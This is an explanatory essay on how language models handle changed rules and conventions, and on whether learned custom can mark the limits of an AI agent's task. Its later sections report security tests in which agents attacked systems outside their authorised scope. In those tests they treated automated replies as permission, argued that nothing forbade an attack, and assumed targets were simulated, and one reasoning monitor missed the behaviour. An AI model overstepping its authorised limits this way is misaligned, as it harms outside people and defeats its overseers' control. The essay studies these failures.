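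Larger models aren't always better at setting aside an old meaning. *Code over Words* (2026) tested Llama models on a game whose rules can change. When the rules were in English, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 kept to the words' usual meanings more than the 8-billion-parameter version did. On the paper's measure, where a negative score means sticking to the old meaning, the larger model scored −0.18 with English rules and +0.29 when the same kind of rule was written as computer code. It could therefore reason from the new rule, but ordinary words, in which most human conventions are expressed, made this harder.

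Training a model by trial and error doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions contained rules contrary to fact. A smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so these results may be weak evidence about today's best systems.

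### Has the rule changed, or did someone make a mistake?

It may be reasonable for a model to ignore a new definition. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 questions about logic and circuits. Seven of the questions changed the meaning of a familiar symbol or part. Claude and ChatGPT each got six of these right, and Gemini got five. With only seven questions, one answer changes a model's score by 14 percentage points.

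In one question, writing two letters side by side meant "or" instead of the usual "and". The models had to simplify an expression that is always true under this definition but reduces to *B* under the standard one. Claude used the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini answered *B*, apparently defaulting to the standard definition.

Another question was about a NAND gate, a circuit part that normally outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The prompt stated that the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. ChatGPT accepted this, but Claude rejected it and used the standard definition. Thota and colleagues mark Claude wrong because the question had set its own rule. But a student who wrote that rule in her notes would probably have confused NAND with AND, and a good tutor would correct her.

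*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour on altered versions of well-known puzzles and mathematics problems. Reasoning models often overrode the new conditions and solved the original version. In one pattern, called "input distrust", the model treats what it has read as an error. Distrust is often sensible, because a convention's stability is evidence that an apparent change is a mistake. For example, most people who write that a week has eight days have made a typing error.

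A tester has to make it clear that the change is deliberate to separate habit from this kind of caution. Wu and colleagues did this for the card game SET, where players look for three cards whose features all match or all differ. They told the models that one rule differed from the original game. GPT-4's score still fell from 100% to 61%.

Sometimes a model has to notice a change that nobody has announced. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count things in altered pictures of familiar objects, such as the stripes in an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added. The models' average accuracy was 17.05%. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% at best, and reasoning beyond that point lowered it.

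A model can also keep an old habit while following the rules. Chess960 is a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a model that had learned ordinary chess opened with one of the same two pawn moves 695 times across the shuffled boards. Stockfish, a strong chess program, chose these two moves 267 times. The moves are legal, but the model's choice of opening depended less than Stockfish's on where the other pieces were.

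### Is an ambulance a vehicle?

The altered tasks all have right answers, but it is often unclear what Hart's rule against vehicles in the park covers. Some American judges have started to ask chatbots about legal wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked a chatbot whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

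Deahl's question is about a brute fact: heat harms dogs whatever anyone thinks, so a vet could show that the model was wrong. The meaning of "landscaping", by contrast, depends on how English speakers use the word, and where they disagree there may be no further fact to discover. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that Newsom's method assumes both that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption.

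Assuming that there is one answer can do harm even if the model knows exactly what people think. Suppose 98 people in 100 say the park rule covers lorries, and 55 say it covers ambulances. A model that answers yes to both agrees with the majority each time, but a judge who sees only two yeses can't tell that people are almost evenly split about ambulances. A yes or a no would also have hidden the split over defunct dollars that Guala and colleagues found.

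*Speaking of Language* (2026), which uses the example of skateboards in the park, reports that leading models' interpretations correlate somewhat with human judgements. These models also depend less than smaller ones on how a question is framed, though they still sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that large-scale training on text is not enough to prepare models for interpretive work and citing evidence that their interpretations are highly sensitive to how a question is phrased.

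Some sensitivity to wording is correct, because "Is an ambulance a vehicle?" and "Does the rule keep ambulances out?" are different questions whose answers can differ. But a model's answer about skateboards shouldn't depend on whether it is asked if the rule covers them or if the rule exempts them. If it answers "covered" in 70 of 100 trials of the first question and "exempt" in 60 of 100 trials of the second, the wording is partly determining its answers, since the two figures total 130 instead of about 100.

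A better answer to a disputed case would report the dispute. Thota and colleagues included seven questions that don't give enough information for a definite answer, and counted a reply as correct if it pointed this out or listed the possibilities. ChatGPT did so on all seven, Claude on six and Gemini on five. These were formal problems, where an expert can see what information is missing. In the ambulance case, a model may have every fact about the ambulance, but people disagree about the answer.

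### New laws and new meanings

Conventions keep changing after a model's training ends. If a country lowers its voting age from 18 to 16 a month later, almost everything the model has read about that country's voting age is out of date. The model has to be told about the change or look it up, and then use the new age wherever it would have used the old one.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests models on databases that contradict familiar facts. The models answer the same questions about an original database and an altered one, and the drop in accuracy measures how far they fall back on what they already believed. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not drop when it only had to look up an entry. It fell by 10.13 percentage points when the model had to combine entries from different tables, and by 18.92 points on the longest problems.

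In the voting example, a model might therefore report the new age correctly but still miscount how many of a family's five children can vote in May. It has to compare each child's birthday with the new age, and it could revert to 18 in any of those comparisons. The databases contained facts rather than laws, so they are indirect evidence for this example. But if the old age did reappear, that would suggest the model stores the convention as many separate facts rather than as one value.

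Some consequences of a change are much harder to work out because they depend on how people react. Younger voters might lead parties to change their policies, or schools to teach more about politics. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models to trace the long-run effects of imaginary changes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but every model was far from perfect. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where more stable mechanisms determine what follows. The effects of changing a convention usually depend on people's responses, which are less predictable.

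Words often change meaning through use, without any announcement. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studies how announcements and usage combine. The experiment gave a model a new meaning for a word, sometimes added a sentence that used the word, and then measured how the model was inclined to complete a further sentence. The announcement alone had a strong effect, and the added sentence alone had very little. An added sentence that fitted the new meaning did little to change the announcement's effect, but one that conflicted with the new meaning could weaken it.

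The model therefore didn't treat the announced meaning as fixed. This is a reasonable way to interpret people, who also weigh rules against practice, as drivers do with speed limits. *Lexical Redefinition* cautions that the results don't show that the model explicitly compares the two kinds of evidence. Someone who announces a definition may also want it to hold whatever comes later, as the author of a contract does, so a model needs to distinguish such definitions from ones that later usage can change.

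### Names that nobody chose

Models can also develop conventions of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game in populations of 24 agents. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

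At first the agents rarely chose the same letter. Then one letter quickly spread, and every agent chose it from then on. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached this agreement by the fifteenth round, and the older Llama 2 reached it later. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds. The letter is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, since the agents do best by matching and any other letter would have worked as well. It isn't common knowledge, though, because no agent knows the population exists.

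Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, though each should win equally often if the agents had no preferences. The favourites depended on the model. The cause wasn't always a preference that each agent had from the start. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, and they chose M on 50.8% of first moves, which is consistent with no preference. Agents nearly always kept their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match.

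The bias appeared after two failures. Agents that had played M and then Q, and whose partners had played the other letter both times, went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. With other histories included, agents chose M about 56% of the time on their third move. More agents then had partners who played M, and success with M made them keep it. A safety test on one agent with no memory would have missed this bias.

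Ashery and colleagues next added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The number depended on the model and on which letter was established. It was as low as 2% of the population for Llama 3 (one agent out of 48) and as high as 67% for Llama 2. Earlier experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. All the agents in a population were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if different models, or models and people, had to agree.

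Anyone who looked at the agents' moves could see which letter had won. The answers in the other experiments can also be checked, with a calculator for sums in base nine, an interpreter for programs with swapped signs, and a survey for people's opinions about skateboards. None of the experiments tests a case where people couldn't recognise a good answer, such as who owns the mine after 40,000 contracts. If AI agents that traded contracts settled on a convention about what counts as ownership, it might be harder for people to identify than a winning letter.

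### When people do less of what happens

The winning letter is a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. Across many runs of the game, you can work out which letter won a particular run from any one agent's later moves, and once you know the letter, you can't learn anything more about one agent's moves from another's. But no human text records the winning letter, so a learner would have to observe these agents to predict them.

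This supports the optimist's claim that conventions can be natural abstractions wherever they are in force. It is less reassuring about *human* conventions, because their importance for prediction depends on how much of what happens is due to people. For example, people in a country might use 30 gigawatts of electricity on weekdays and 24 at weekends, while its AI systems use electricity on a schedule unrelated to the week, with demand that typically varies by 1 gigawatt around its average. If we ignore the weather, the difference between weekdays and weekends accounts for about 88% of the variation in total daily demand. If the AI systems' demand grows until it typically varies by 4 gigawatts, the figure drops to 31%, although people's habits haven't changed.

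Human conventions would still matter a good deal in such a country. AI systems that work for people have to deal with paydays, school holidays and shop opening hours, and systems trained on human text may keep following human practices among themselves. Still, a learner with limited capacity would gain less from representing the week in detail and more from learning how the machines schedule their work.

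## Whether a convention can mark the limits of an AI system's task

A system that plans deliveries has to know when the shops open, or its vans will arrive while the shops are closed. Some safety proposals rely much more on human conventions. They call for a powerful AI system that does one job and leaves the rest of the world alone. Such a system needs some idea of its *task domain*, the part of the world and the kinds of action that people understand the job to cover.

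### Systems with one job

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what goals would be safe to give a system far more capable than people. Describing how it should behave in general looks extremely hard, since the description would have to settle every trade-off in every situation. Bostrom thinks it may be easier to have the system limit itself to acting on a small scale, in a narrow setting and in only a few ways, which he calls *domesticity*. His example is a system that only answers questions. If its sole goal were to answer correctly, it would have a reason to make sure people asked it easy questions. Bostrom therefore suggests adding a second goal, to affect the world as little as possible except through its answers.

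Yudkowsky's version is the *task-directed AGI*. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. A task-directed one carries out a series of orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. "Clean this kitchen by six" qualifies, but "Keep the world as clean as possible" doesn't, because more effort would always achieve a little more. Yudkowsky expects such a system to be easier to build safely than one that pursues human values as a whole, since its builders don't have to specify all those values.

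His test case is a request for two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. Nobody knows how to make them, so the system would need biotechnology well beyond ours, which it could also use for many other things. The difficulty is getting the strawberries without anything strange or destructive happening along the way. In the 2021 discussion of Wentworth's proposal, the commenter who doubted that justice was natural thought natural abstractions should help somewhat with this problem, and perhaps even with the requirement not to wreck anything else. The commenter was more optimistic about plans that need only some human concepts to be natural than about plans that need all of them to be.

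Strawberries, plates and cells are good candidates for natural abstractions. Damage is harder to recognise from physics alone. Running a bath moves 150 kilograms of water and usually harms nobody, while burning a signed will destroys a few grams of paper and may deprive someone of a house. A system that only kept its physical effects small would avoid running the bath but not burning the will. To tell which changes count as damage, it has to know institutional facts as well as physical ones.

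A task domain makes this easier, because the system doesn't need a full list of what people value. It only has to recognize that burning a will isn't part of making strawberries. But it can't avoid every effect outside the task, since the laboratory will use electricity, make noise and produce waste. People accept some side effects of a job as normal and object to others, so the system still has to know their customs.

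### The limits of cleaning a kitchen

The request to clean a kitchen has several kinds of limits, and a model may learn some much better than others. On all three views, a capable model will learn the physical limits, such as the walls, the drain and the reach of the machine's arm, since even Yudkowsky expects an AI to share concepts that serve only to predict the natural world. But on the third view, a model trained on people's verdicts may aim for worktops that *look* clean.

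However, physical limits are a poor guide to where the job ends. If the neighbour's door is unlocked, a machine can reach their kitchen as easily as the larder. It could also blast grease out of the extractor duct with steam, which would clean this kitchen but dirty the flat upstairs.

Ownership puts the neighbour's kitchen out of bounds whether or not the door is locked. Information about ownership is highly redundant, because the name on the bell, the gas bill and the person who complains about intruders all identify the same owner. The optimist therefore has good grounds to expect any learner that predicts life in the building to learn the concept of ownership. A sceptic can agree but still doubt that the model will treat ownership as a reason to stay out. The third view predicts that the model will make mistakes where people are wrong about the facts. For example, it might get the owner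 of a food mixer wrong if everyone in the flat assumes the mixer came with it, when a former tenant only lent it to them.

Permission is harder to learn about because a few words can change it. If the neighbour calls out "do mine while you're at it", the cleaner may now go into her kitchen, though nothing physical about it has changed. Her words count only if she has the right to let people in and understands what she is agreeing to. A system that searches for plans may find ways to get apparent permission without meeting these conditions. For example, it could push a notice under her door saying that it will take silence as consent. People might accept this permission for years, as they might a forged banknote, and then reject it when they learned where it came from.

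A person's role limits what she may do even with things she is free to touch. A cleaner may throw out a rotten lettuce, but she may not cancel the family's grocery order, even if that would keep the fridge tidy. People write a lot about roles, in job descriptions, complaints and advice columns, so a model trained on text has plenty to learn from. But these customs developed around human workers. Nobody has needed to tell cleaners not to redesign the plumbing, because they lack the time and tools to do it. Custom would only partly define the role of a machine that could do it in an afternoon.

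The speaker may mean something narrower or wider than any of these limits. The oven can wait if her mother is coming at six, but it may be the main reason she asked if she has to hand the flat back to the landlord tomorrow. The optimist's view helps least here, because the relevant fact concerns two people and lasts one afternoon, much like a private signal between friends. The sceptic expects a machine that never tires to misjudge when the remaining dirt isn't worth the effort.

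The third view is more encouraging about the speaker's meaning than about ownership. What she meant is usually close to what she would say if asked, and a model that has learned how people judge should predict that well. Its predictions will be less reliable for plans she has never imagined or couldn't follow. The model can also ask her, but it would be little help if it asked about every jar.

### Custom or a written list

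The speaker could write the limits down instead. Her list might cover the rooms, the appliances, what to throw away, how much to spend and whom to call if something breaks. This would help where her household is unusual, for example if half the fridge belongs to a lodger. It would also make a breach easier to prove.

No list covers everything, so she has to decide how the machine should treat actions she left out. If it may do anything the list doesn't forbid, its search for the best plan will tend to find actions she failed to forbid. A machine limited to what the list allows will stop when it needs to use the light switch, if she didn't list that. People avoid both problems by using custom to interpret a list, so a machine given written limits still needs to learn the unwritten ones.

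AI developers rely on the same mixture. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the harm from an assistant's errors. In an account of its approach to the document, OpenAI explains that the Model Spec also covers incomplete instructions, especially when an agent has to fill in the details by itself. The obvious source for those details is what the agent has learned about people.

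Writing down a limit also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to it. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, in training. The preface says that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that Claude might not always match its ideals. A model can misread the word "bounds", or read it correctly and still go past the bounds it was given.

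### When agents left the exercise

Security tests offer some evidence about how well agents keep to a task. In a common exercise, an AI agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers decide which systems it may attack. This limit is institutional, because whether an action is legitimate or a crime can depend on whether the computer's owner has agreed to the test.

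The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such exercises on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire setting, so the agent's actions could not hurt anyone. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity. It looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later use, against targets outside the exercise.

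Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target elsewhere on the internet.

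Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed an attack after AISI had given it a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra justified its actions by claiming they weren't dangerous or that nothing prohibited them. When the ordinary ways of finishing a task have failed, a larger share of the remaining plans will be ones people never meant to allow.

OpenAI's own findings are more favourable. In its safety overview for the launch, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor. It also found that Astra broke restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results could be right, since a model may keep to its limits better across many tasks but worse in one demanding kind of test. GPT-5.5's score of zero is also uncertain, because a model with no failures in 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of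 nearly 6%.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier security work, as TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Such safeguards can prevent harm without making the model better at recognising where a task ends.

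In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. None of the prompts listed the systems that were in scope.

The instructions in AISI's own tests in July were more explicit. OpenAI explains that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't specify how the agents could use the internet, which AISI had left on so that they could download tools. AISI found that agents still acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its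 43 runs, or about 21%.

Some of these agents therefore had no written limit, some had one with a gap, and Astra sometimes ignored one that was fairly complete. The models and tasks were too different for the rates to show how much it helps to make instructions clearer.

### What the agents got wrong

An agent might go beyond its task because it doesn't represent the limit, applies the limit wrongly to a new case, or recognises the limit but doesn't act on it. In principle, two tests can distinguish these explanations.

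| Explanation | If someone asks whether the action is within the task | If someone states plainly that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent the limit | It can only guess | It carries on |
| The model extends the limit wrongly | It answers yes | It stops |
| The model doesn't act on the limit | It answers no | It carries on |

Astra probably represents limits of this kind, because it often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. Help Net Security reports that in some of these cases Astra had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Those cases are harder to explain as a mistake about what counts as "permission" than if Astra had believed that a person with authority sent the reply. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, but GPT-5.5 also never completed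 an attack, so asking first is not a good measure of restraint.

The clearest case of a wrong extension is Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour in one of the four earlier incidents. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched that of the fictional target. It treated a physical limit (what it could reach) as an institutional one (what it was allowed to attack). When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic still calls the model's behaviour reckless because it almost never checked its assumption.

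Mythos 5 seems more like a model that can recognise a limit but doesn't act on it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July test in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers also edited its summary of the work so far to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this didn't lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

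Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so the situation alone doesn't explain the attack. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, so the problem isn't unique to Mythos 5.

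Knowing that an action causes harm doesn't quite settle whether it is in scope. Knocking down a wall can be part of a builder's job even though the builder knows the noise will bother the neighbours. The edited summary came closer to testing scope because it described the target as unconnected to the exercise, but it changed both who the target was and whether the target was real. A better experiment would vary these separately, with real and simulated targets both inside and outside the stated scope. A model that acts on the limit should leave out-of-scope targets alone, whether they are real or simulated.

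The difference matters because these agents often claimed that their targets were simulated. They were right in the September test of Astra and in the recreations of the July test. An agent that works this out may conclude that nobody can get hurt, and its behaviour may then poorly predict how it would treat a real person. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results on Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, partly because Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for deciding that people were simulated.

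Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased in the same way in one of the four earlier incidents. When other copies of the model were shown single pieces of evidence from the incident without the history, they were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system. Mythos 5 stood down in replays of that incident when the evidence was unambiguous, but weaker evidence made little difference. In July, Anthropic had suggested that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it shouldn't have based such strong claims on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

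The model's internal activity might show more directly what it represented, but Anthropic's analyses only weakly suggest that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state. The published results are therefore better at showing that a model *could* recognise a limit than at showing whether it did so when it acted.

Newer models did better in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. A request to clean a kitchen gives a model much less reason to exceed the limits of its task than an exercise it can't complete within them.

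A locked door would keep a cleaning machine out of the neighbour's kitchen even if the machine had learned nothing about property. Similarly, Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its four incidents. Supervision that depends on the agent's own account is weaker. One monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.
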